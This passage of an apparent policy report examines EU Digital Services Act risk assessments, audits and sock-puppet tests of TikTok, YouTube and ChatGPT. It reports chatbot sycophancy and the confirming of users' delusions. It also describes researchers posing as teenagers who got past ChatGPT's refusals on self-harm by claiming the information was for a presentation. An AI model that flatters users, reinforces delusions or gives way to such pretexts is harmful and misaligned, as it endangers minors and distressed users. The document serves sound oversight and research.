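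Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, which removal figures leave out. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission says the button stops working because TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's stated wish to see less of something. Amnesty International had already reported similar rabbit holes from tests with artificial accounts.

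One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible, because testers can see in the feed whether a safeguard reduces repetition. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and it has not published how often dispersion failed or for how many users. TikTok maintains that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent the platform's architecture. The findings give good reason to doubt TikTok's Medium rating, but they can't support a more accurate one until more of the evidence is public.

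Neither set of findings is final. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission has to consult the European Board before it decides. A fine could follow in 2027, according to the Reuters report *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

At this stage, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on what users explicitly say they want. That is sensible for a feed, but it could cause serious problems in a chatbot because people can sincerely ask for flattery. A thumbs-up on an answer is a very explicit statement of preference, and such ratings were among the reward signals behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A chatbot's maker would need evidence of what helps users as well as what they say they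 like.

### Generative AI in the 2026 filings

In 2025, most companies with designated services rated generative AI as an emerging threat, and in 2026 they treated it as part of the risks they already assess, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Google's additions are the most relevant to private conversation. It added risks concerning people who use AI when thinking about suicide and self-harm, and cited growing signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

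X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce but, despite the investigation into Grok, wrote mostly about images that people make elsewhere. AliExpress reported that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to detect. TikTok labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, but did not make clear how many AI-generated videos there were in total.

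TikTok's figure is a count without a total to compare it with, and a chatbot company could easily report its work on dependence in the same way. For example, it could say that it showed ten million reminders to take a break without saying how many users needed one or what they did next. Google can list unhealthy relationships as a risk without any data, but to rate their probability it has to define one clearly enough that two people reading the same chats would usually agree on whether it was present.

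### How many ChatGPT users are in distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI published something closer to a probability. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contain signs of serious trouble. The last column of the table shows each share multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly users OpenAI gave that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
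|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, revised them with mental health experts and used them to analyze real conversations. For emotional reliance, the guide separates ordinary use from attachment at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in method can change the results considerably because these conversations are rare.

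An example with invented error rates shows how false positives can inflate a company's estimate. Suppose that 700 of a million users, or 0.07%, show signs of psychosis or mania. If detection software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 630 people correctly and 9,993 by mistake, so about 94% of the flags are wrong. A company that simply counted flags would report a share of 1.06%, about fifteen times the true share. Even if the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, the 999 mistakes would outnumber the 630 correct flags.

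A company that knows its error rates can correct for them. Write *r* for the share of users the software flags, *s* for the share of true cases it catches and *f* for the share of other users it flags by mistake:

true share = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the numbers above, this is (1.0623% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which correctly gives 0.07%. But the company has to estimate *f*, and a small error in *f* changes the result greatly. If the company estimates *f* at 0.95%, the formula gives 0.126%. If it estimates 1.05%, the formula gives 0.014%, one ninth as much. To estimate *f* to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check the chats of about 150,000 randomly chosen users who show no such signs.

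Having people review only the flagged chats is cheaper and removes most of the false alarms. But it does not find the cases the software missed, and it lets reviewers read very private conversations. The reviewers may also disagree. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

A weekly share is also hard to interpret when the condition can last longer than a week. If the same people show heightened attachment every week, the yearly figure is also 0.15%. If different people show it each week, the yearly figure is 52 times as large, or 7.8% of users, assuming that the user base stays the same. The actual figure is presumably somewhere in between. Lasting attachment among 1.2 million people would call for different safeguards than a single week of it among 62 million, and OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by following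 the same accounts over time.

None of these shares measures how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so many people with psychosis would be using it even if it had no effect on them. Isolating its effect requires a comparison, such as between two versions of the model or between the same users before and after a change.

OpenAI also measured the model's replies, the part of the problem it controls most directly. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, and by about 80% in those with signs of emotional reliance. These estimates are much more relevant to OpenAI's safeguard than TikTok's removal figures are to dispersion, because OpenAI measured what it had changed. But better replies may not reduce emotional reliance, since people could become just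 as attached to a chatbot that regularly encourages them to call their friends.

### System cards

For most chatbots, the closest thing to a public risk assessment is the system card, a document in which a company describes the tests it ran on a new model and the risks it found. The cards differ widely in how they treat conversation.

According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In a sample of real traffic, it then found that sycophancy in replies to free users was 69% lower than with GPT-4o, and 75% lower in replies to paying users. These figures are relative, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. If OpenAI used similar scoring in training and in the later measurement, any subtle flattery that the scoring misses would remain after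 training and also be left out of the measured rate.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, relies more on simulation. One model plays the user over many turns, and another rates the transcript for sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and other faults. This method can test long conversations without anyone reading real people's chats, but it can't measure how the assistant affects a person's life outside the conversation.

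Google's November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro focuses on dangerous capabilities, including harmful manipulation and help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google named unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk in its 2026 DSA filing, but they are not among the critical capabilities in the framework behind the safety report. A company can therefore list different risks for different readers.

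The cards also describe a model, while the DSA requires an assessment of a whole service, including its system prompt, memory and notifications. Each company chooses its own tests and scales, so a reader can't use the cards to judge whether ChatGPT flatters people more than Claude does.

### What a useful assessment of ChatGPT would contain

The steps in Articles 34 and 35 need no change for chatbots, because assessing severity, probability and residual risk doesn't depend on a service ranking posts. The indicators that the Commission accused TikTok of ignoring also apply unchanged. Without reading any messages, OpenAI can measure how long people use ChatGPT at night and how often they open it. These measurements are only a first filter, since they may not distinguish a nurse on night shifts from someone who can't sleep without talking to a chatbot.

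To assess emotional dependence better, OpenAI would have to follow users over months and ask some of them about sleep, friendships and whether they had put off seeking help. It should base its severity rating on those answers and rate minors and people in crisis separately, because an average over all users would hide the severity for these groups, just as TikTok's single rating does.

Sycophancy has to be measured differently. A tester can give ChatGPT the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and measure how far the verdict shifts. Such tests are easy enough to repeat for every version, but OpenAI would have to supplement them with samples of real chats, where memory and a long history of chats with the user may make the model more agreeable. Severity depends heavily on the subject. Praising a mediocre poem does little harm, but praising a decision to stop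 taking medication could kill someone, so a single overall rate of flattery would be nearly useless. Anthropic has tried to grade severity in its study of disempowerment in chats with Claude.

To assess the risk that remains after a safeguard is added, the company should measure the same quantity before and after the change, publish the error range and decide in advance what result would stop a release. TikTok's report fell short on the before-and-after measurement, and a chatbot company could repeat the mistake by citing the number of prompts it blocked. Blocked prompts, like removed videos, involve content that breaks a rule, so counting them would miss most flattery and dependence, which mostly develop in conversations that break no rules.

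The duty to assess a function before launch may miss important changes to chatbots, because it covers only functions likely to have a critical impact on a service's risks, and the company makes that prediction itself. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so a rule that depended on the company's expectations might not have covered it, even though the update led to the clearest case of sycophancy on record. Running a fixed set of tests before every change to the model or system prompt would avoid the need to predict which changes matter.

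A self-assessment is least able to show what a company optimizes its chatbot for. A thorough report on ChatGPT would list the reward signals and the metrics that OpenAI uses to choose between versions. But OpenAI would decide how much of this to include, and readers could not tell if it had left out a reward signal.

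## Independent audits paid for by the company

Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of these self-assessments by a firm that the company chooses and pays. The firm must also judge whether the service meets each of its other duties, from writing clear terms and conditions to handling complaints quickly.

### How an audit works

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the European Commission adopted in October 2023, sets out the procedure. Before the audit begins, the company describes its internal controls (the processes and tests it uses to stay compliant) and the benchmarks it uses to judge its performance. The auditor can then demand whatever else the work requires, including personal data, interviews with staff and access to test environments. The company may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. It also can't hire a firm that has advised it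 on complying with the DSA, though it can hire the firm that audits its accounts.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Positive means the auditor has a high, but not absolute, level of confidence that the company complied. Comments may criticize the company's benchmarks or suggest improvements, but they don't change the finding of compliance. An auditor who can't reach that level of confidence either way has to explain why.

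A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It may decline to follow them if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken, according to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

Because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, the overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing services. Suppose an auditor judges a service on 50 duties, and each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others. The chance of at least one negative is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. If the chance per duty were 11%, the chance of at least one negative would be 99.7%, so a service could almost halve its failures and still get the same overall opinion.

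### Results so far

Auditors examined 19 services in the first round, and companies published the reports in late 2024. Every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Under the Commission's rules, the other 18 services should therefore have received a negative overall opinion. But KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share of negative overall opinions at 84%, or 16 of 19, so auditors don't seem to have applied the rule every time.

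The second round, from late 2025, covered 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, the adult webcam site Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of their duties. Conclusions on individual duties changed more than the overall opinions did. KPMG found that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while positive conclusions with comments fell from 17% to 15% and negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%.

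Some of this is probably real improvement, but KPMG is an auditor in this market, and its percentages exclude the duties on which auditors withheld a conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion, the share of negatives falls even if the service hasn't changed. X's results improved at least partly in this way after it switched auditors.

KPMG's second-round figures for the duties that matter most for feeds and chatbots look like this:

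| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| State the recommender's main parameters, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer an option without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Services did much better on the recommender duties, but these are also much easier to meet, because a company can list its main parameters correctly without showing that they are safe. Several auditors commented that services said too little about how they weight the parameters. The weights can decide which post comes first, as the example of the two posts on X showed. Auditors do sometimes judge a design directly. One gave a platform a negative conclusion under the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces, citing infinite scroll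 and time-limited offers.

Companies had not published all the reports of the 2026 round by December 1, according to Scott and Jahangir. In one published report, the consultancy FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to check the age of all visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. The 2026 round will be difficult to compare with earlier ones because auditors now also have to check commitments on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data.

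### What the auditors tested

Most of the first-round auditors came from three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a general standard rooted in financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, watch procedures, interview managers and repeat selected steps. This works reasonably well for financial records, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a feed can change without anyone deciding to change it, because its models keep retraining on new data.

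Auditors also accepted very different evidence for the same duty. The DSA bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY passed both Meta and Google on this duty. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the ages users entered themselves. For YouTube, it reported that the system sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but it gave no accuracy figures. On another duty, by contrast, KPMG said it couldn't tell whether TikTok's feed options had worked properly throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the recommender.

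Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive conclusions based on unsupported claims. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish a pattern, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures. Still, if clients lose positive conclusions because their auditors are candid, auditors will learn to disclose less.

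According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY's criteria for auditing Facebook mostly repeated the wording of the DSA and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. Meta defines "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. It treats someone as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks that person for 24 hours. EY's contract with Meta specified that EY would not offer legal interpretations. In practice, EY checked whether Meta had followed its own reading of the law. The definitions are still among the most useful parts of the reports, because outsiders can now argue about whether 72 hours is quick enough.

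The Commission is partly responsible for this. Under its rules, auditors should base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor considers poor, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, regardless of how the company interprets it. He is probably right, since a delegated regulation can't override the law it supplements, but an audit firm that follows the Commission's text has a decent defense.

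Auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and model documentation to confirm that the main parameters matched the public description, but this check can't show whether the recommender harms anyone. The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms only when they have reasonable doubts, and Holznagel thinks years of research and press coverage should have raised such doubts.

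EY's audit lacked even simple tests. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option for a feed without profiling did not stay switched on. EY did not raise the problem, although anyone with a phone could have found it.

The auditors' main reply is that the law sets no clear benchmarks. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of Articles 34 and 35 and wants further guidance. Albert criticizes the audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* but agrees that the duties are new and have no settled benchmarks. The reply is fair on the question of how much risk is too much, but it doesn't explain why EY left out its accuracy figures for YouTube or didn't find out whether a setting stays on.

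### X replaces its auditor

According to Albert, FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but could not produce the document. FTI also criticized X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risks.

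X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's ongoing investigation, uncertainty about what the duties meant and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired a different firm, BDO.

BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry coalition called the European Contact Group, which advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. BDO followed this advice, so nobody checked in the second round whether X had fixed the problems FTI had found.

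The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The rules allow an auditor to withhold a conclusion when the evidence is insufficient, but EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook while reporting that Meta had cooperated fully, so the only evidence it lacked was whatever the Commission might have had. FTI reached its conclusions about X during an investigation, which suggests the other firms could have done the same.

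X may have had other reasons for changing auditors. AliExpress changed auditors too, and some EU rules on financial audits require companies to do so periodically. Pornhub kept FTI after a bad result, so an auditor that criticizes a company doesn't always lose it as a client. X also did not get a better overall grade. KPMG reports that BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations, although none of its conclusions on individual duties was negative. X did, however, get a report without FTI's specific criticisms.

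The DSA forbids fees that depend on an audit's result. But a company can still decline to rehire its auditor, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. That incentive exists even if X changed auditors for an innocent reason.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have voluntarily begun to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company and have agreed rights to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in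 models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for examining how models work.

On paper, a DSA auditor has access comparable to METR's at Anthropic. The DSA auditor also has a wider remit, because the law sets the list of duties to check. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, so a subject left out of every agreement may go unexamined.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

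Companies can also redact DSA audits, but they should mark each redaction visibly and have to justify it to the European Commission and the national regulator, according to the Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act*. A private agreement between a company and an assessor creates no such legal duty.

METR has said in the past that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits, so it has no fee to lose. Payment terms matter more for Goodfire, which is a business. METR still depends on Anthropic's permission to be there, but it has criticized the company, writing in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research had accelerated. By contrast, the large accounting firms reached no negative conclusion on systemic risk in the first round of DSA audits.

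METR's November assessment did not examine how Claude treats lonely or distressed users. But if a company agreed, an embedded assessor could study sycophancy without waiting for a legal definition, because the assessor publishes findings and doesn't have to decide whether anyone has broken the law.

### When an audit of ChatGPT could become public

For a service's first audit, the audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation. The auditor has to finish the report within a year of that start. The Commission designated ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, which gives the following timetable.

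| Step | Time allowed | Latest date for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The audited period begins | Four months after notification | Early January 2027 |
| The auditor completes the report | One year after the period begins | Early January 2028 |
| OpenAI adopts its response | One month after receiving the recommendations | Early February 2028 |
| OpenAI publishes both | Three months after receiving the report | Early April 2028 |

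The date could be earlier if the auditor finishes early or OpenAI publishes quickly, but the first 19 services used most of the time they had. The Commission designated them in April 2023, their auditors' reports were due around the start of September 2024, and most of the public saw nothing until late November. The online shop Temu, designated on May 31, 2024, had not published an audit when KPMG made its count in December 2025, but by the same calculation it had until the end of that month.

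The audited period has to end before the report is due so that the auditor has time to write it. The second audit report from X (2025) covers August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, and BDO completed it two months later. If OpenAI's auditor works at the same pace, the report will cover ChatGPT from January to about October 2027. By April 2028, the newest behavior it covers will be five months old and the oldest fifteen.

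The public may never see OpenAI's first risk assessment, which OpenAI must complete when the stricter duties begin in January 2027. The Commission interprets the law as requiring companies to publish risk assessments only from the year of their first audit report, though it encourages them to publish the earlier one too.

### What an auditor could certify about ChatGPT

The auditor's rights of access don't need to change for a chatbot. The Commission's rules already cover chat functions built on large language models, and they require auditors to examine the company's controls first and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. An auditor could ask to see ChatGPT's reward signals, their weights and the metrics OpenAI uses to choose between versions. EY compared YouTube's code with its public description, and OpenAI's auditor could compare ChatGPT's training with the promise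 in the Model Spec not to optimize for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An audit could be the best legal way to find out what ChatGPT is optimized for, provided that the designation covers enough of ChatGPT and OpenAI doesn't redact the answer as confidential.

A yearly audit is also well suited to checking how OpenAI releases new versions. The auditor could list every version from the past year and ask whether OpenAI tested it for sycophancy before release, what result would have stopped the release and who approved any exception. Written records can answer these questions, and the answers stay useful after OpenAI retires the model. A procedural audit in April 2025 could have found that OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although critics of the DSA audits complain that they focus too much on procedure. But the auditor would have needed to know that such a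 test should exist, and OpenAI's list of benchmarks would not have included one.

Auditors would have to change how they sample, because a sample spread evenly over a year can miss a flaw in a short-lived version. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 conversations this way, and a flawed version was live for only four days. About 11 of the conversations will come from that version. If it flatters users in 30% of conversations and all other versions do so in 10%, the auditor should expect about three flattering conversations among the 11. But a normal version would produce three or more about 9% of the time by chance, so the auditor couldn't be confident that anything was wrong. The Commission's rules already require samples to take account of changes to the service. For a chatbot, this should mean a separate sample for each version, including versions that the company withdrew.

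No sampling method can make up for the lack of a legal standard. An auditor can measure how often ChatGPT flatters people, but the DSA doesn't specify how often is too often, so the auditor would probably start from OpenAI's benchmark. Suppose the benchmark allowed each version to be up to 5% more sycophantic than the one before. Sycophancy could then rise by 28% over five versions, and every version would pass. Even an auditor who considered the benchmark far too lax would be steered toward "positive with comments".

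The Commission could help by publishing guidelines on conversational risks, as it did in July 2025 for the protection of minors. KPMG expects those guidelines to become the main benchmark for that duty, although they are not binding. Guidelines for chatbots could specify a standard set of tests for flattery, without having to define it in general, and require companies to report the results for every version.

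A yearly audit can't certify that ChatGPT is free of sycophancy at the time people read the report, because OpenAI will have changed the model by then. An audit of documents and controls also can't show whether months of conversation have made someone dependent. If the Commission opened an investigation into either problem, an auditor following the industry's guidance would probably withhold any conclusion on it.

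## Tests with artificial users

An auditor hired under Article 37 works mostly from what the company supplies. Researchers can also test a service without the company's help by posing as its users. In a sock-puppet audit, they run artificial accounts and record what the system shows each one. They control everything an account does, so they can change one detail, such as its stated age, and see whether the feed changes.

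### How to audit a feed with puppets

Researchers start by creating accounts that the platform will treat as ordinary users. They have to do more than enter an age and a country, because the platform can also detect where an account connects from. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes accounts that connected through residential internet addresses in the United States, with language and time zone set to match.

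Researchers then train the puppets by scripting behavior that signals an interest. A simple script opens a politician's channel and watches the videos. Newer scripts use a language model to choose which posts to engage with. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one puppet on TikTok and one on Instagram using SOAP, software that Bekavac and colleagues developed to investigate systemic risks under the DSA. A Gemini model examined each post, and the puppet liked the ones about an election. It waited one to ten seconds between actions and stopped after about 100 posts.

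Researchers should then check that the training worked. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed about 60 recommended videos for each of their 25 puppets to confirm that TikTok had picked up the puppet's intended political leaning. Without this check, they couldn't have told whether a feed stayed the same because TikTok ignores politics or because the puppet's activity never showed a clear leaning.

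The software records posts as they appear, which matters because some soon become unavailable. When Bekavac and Mayer looked again for the TikTok videos their puppet had seen, 18% were unavailable at the first check and 23% at the last, about two weeks later. At the last check, only 54% of the political videos were still online, compared with 79% of the others, so researchers who collected the videos then would have missed many of the most important ones.

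Finally, researchers compare the puppet's feed with a control. Suppose a 13-year-old's account and a 40-year-old's account follow the same script, and diet videos fill 16% of the child's feed and 10% of the adult's (the figures are invented). Feeds vary somewhat at random, so this is evidence of different treatment only if the gap is larger than the usual gap between two identical accounts. Researchers therefore need several puppets of each kind. Bekavac and Mayer used two puppets without a control. Politics filled about 41% of the Instagram feed and 10% of the TikTok feed, but one puppet followed an American election and the other a German one, months apart, so the difference doesn't show that Instagram promotes politics more. The study didn't need to show this, because its subject was how much of each feed the platforms make available to researchers.

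### Did YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers step by step to extremist videos. Two large audits tested this claim. Both are old, so their results may not describe YouTube today, but together they show how much an audit's findings depend on the choice of control.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. To place a video on this scale, they looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known left-wing figures (*L*) and right-wing figures (*R*) those people followed:

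slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

A video shared only by followers of the left scores −1, and one shared only by followers of the right scores +1. Each puppet watched 100 videos from its own group for 30 seconds apiece. The researchers recorded the puppet's homepage and then had the puppet follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos.

The top homepage recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and 24.1% of the centrist ones, so training had a large effect. But the videos barely became more extreme along the trail. The average slant of the very right-wing videos that the very-right puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. At most 2.5% of recommendations came from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic, yet 32% of the puppets encountered at least one. These figures are compatible, since a 2.5% chance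 at each of 20 steps gives about a 40% chance over the whole trail.

An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), used the same number of puppets and videos and reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The measured rise, from 0.78 to 0.83, was also small. With more than five million test videos, almost any difference is statistically significant, so readers should check the size of a difference before relying on how it is described.

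These puppets only followed recommendations, so they couldn't show what a person would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this with the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. They chose 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from a group that watched mainly far-right news. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. A control bot then went on to the 60 videos the real person had watched next. Of the other bots, one always took the top "up next" suggestion, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers then subtracted:

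user's own contribution = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

On average, the result was positive for all three rules, so people chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have given them. The gap was small for centrists and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another experiment, bots switched from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 moderate videos, although a few were still on the homepage after 90.

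The experiment was limited because the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days, and the records covered only desktop computers. Some of what the subtraction counts as the user's own contribution may also have come from the recommender, because the real person's choices were already partly a response to what YouTube had suggested.

The two audits disagree less than they seem to, because whether a recommender amplifies or moderates a taste depends on which comparison the researcher makes. In Haroon's audit, a very-right puppet had watched only very right-wing videos, and about two thirds of its top recommendations were of that kind. Its recommendations were further to the right than a centrist puppet's, but milder than the videos it had already watched.

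### Recent audits of TikTok

Amnesty International tested what TikTok recommends when a child takes an interest in sad videos. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, reports that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Dittmer writes from Amnesty's perspective, and TikTok disputes such findings, pointing to its rules and user controls. Testing a handful of accounts is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but not how many children this happens to.

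*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) describes a larger test, in which artificial users posing as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden collected 36,971 videos. When they searched for harmful keywords, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, but the searches affected their feeds only temporarily. The highest share of harmful videos from scrolling alone was 48.6%, for the Italian 19-year-old.

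A language model assigned those labels, and it agreed only moderately with native speakers. Its kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if the model and the speakers each called 30% of videos harmful, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean they agreed on about 76%. If the model was stricter in Italian than in Swedish, that alone could produce a difference between countries.

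Some researchers use puppets to rule out explanations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 experiments, which found a skew toward Republican videos. Republican videos might simply have been more popular, so the researchers modeled which videos TikTok would have recommended based only on views, likes, shares and followers, and compared the result with the actual feeds. This comparison can rule out popularity as the explanation, but it doesn't identify what TikTok optimizes for.

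Audits of TikTok also go out of date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues revisited several in 2025 and reported that their findings were hard to reproduce and short-lived. Auditors of chatbots should expect their own findings to hold up no better.

### Posing as shoppers, teenagers and people losing touch with reality

OpenAI expanded advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, which gives it a possible reason to steer shoppers. Soon afterwards, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, took 117 shopping questions that real people had typed to chatbots. They put each question three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, and also to ChatGPT and Gemini through their paid developer interfaces (APIs), and obtained 1,536 responses.

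ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something. Gemini did so in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

The products were much less stable. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products they shared by the number of different products named across both. If each answer names three phones and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. For the same question asked twice, ChatGPT's average overlap was about 0.18, Gemini's 0.29 and AI Overviews' 0.42. These figures are somewhat too low, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. Still, a shopper who relied on ChatGPT's confident pick might have received a different one an hour later. To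 find out whether advertising affects the picks, researchers would have to repeat the questions in similar markets with and without ads.

For the August 2025 report *Fake Friend*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they could often get around the refusal by saying the information was for a presentation. They then sent 60 prompts to the API 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. In October 2025 the group compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 on 120 prompts and found that GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 52 of them and GPT-5 to 63.

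One-question tests can't show whether a chatbot gradually gives in to a user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 conversations in which a user develops a delusion over 12 messages. The user might begin with a vague sense of having a special mission and end by planning to act on it. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how far it confirmed the delusion, and the average was 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or otherwise tried to make the user safer. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or the plan. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. The design is still useful because it tests whole conversations.

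### The API is not the product

Researchers like APIs because they can choose the exact model and send thousands of prompts cheaply. But the ChatGPT that consumers use also includes a system prompt, a search system and other components that the API may lack or handle differently. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API within a third of a second of capturing ChatGPT's answer in the web interface. On average, the two answers shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed as sources.

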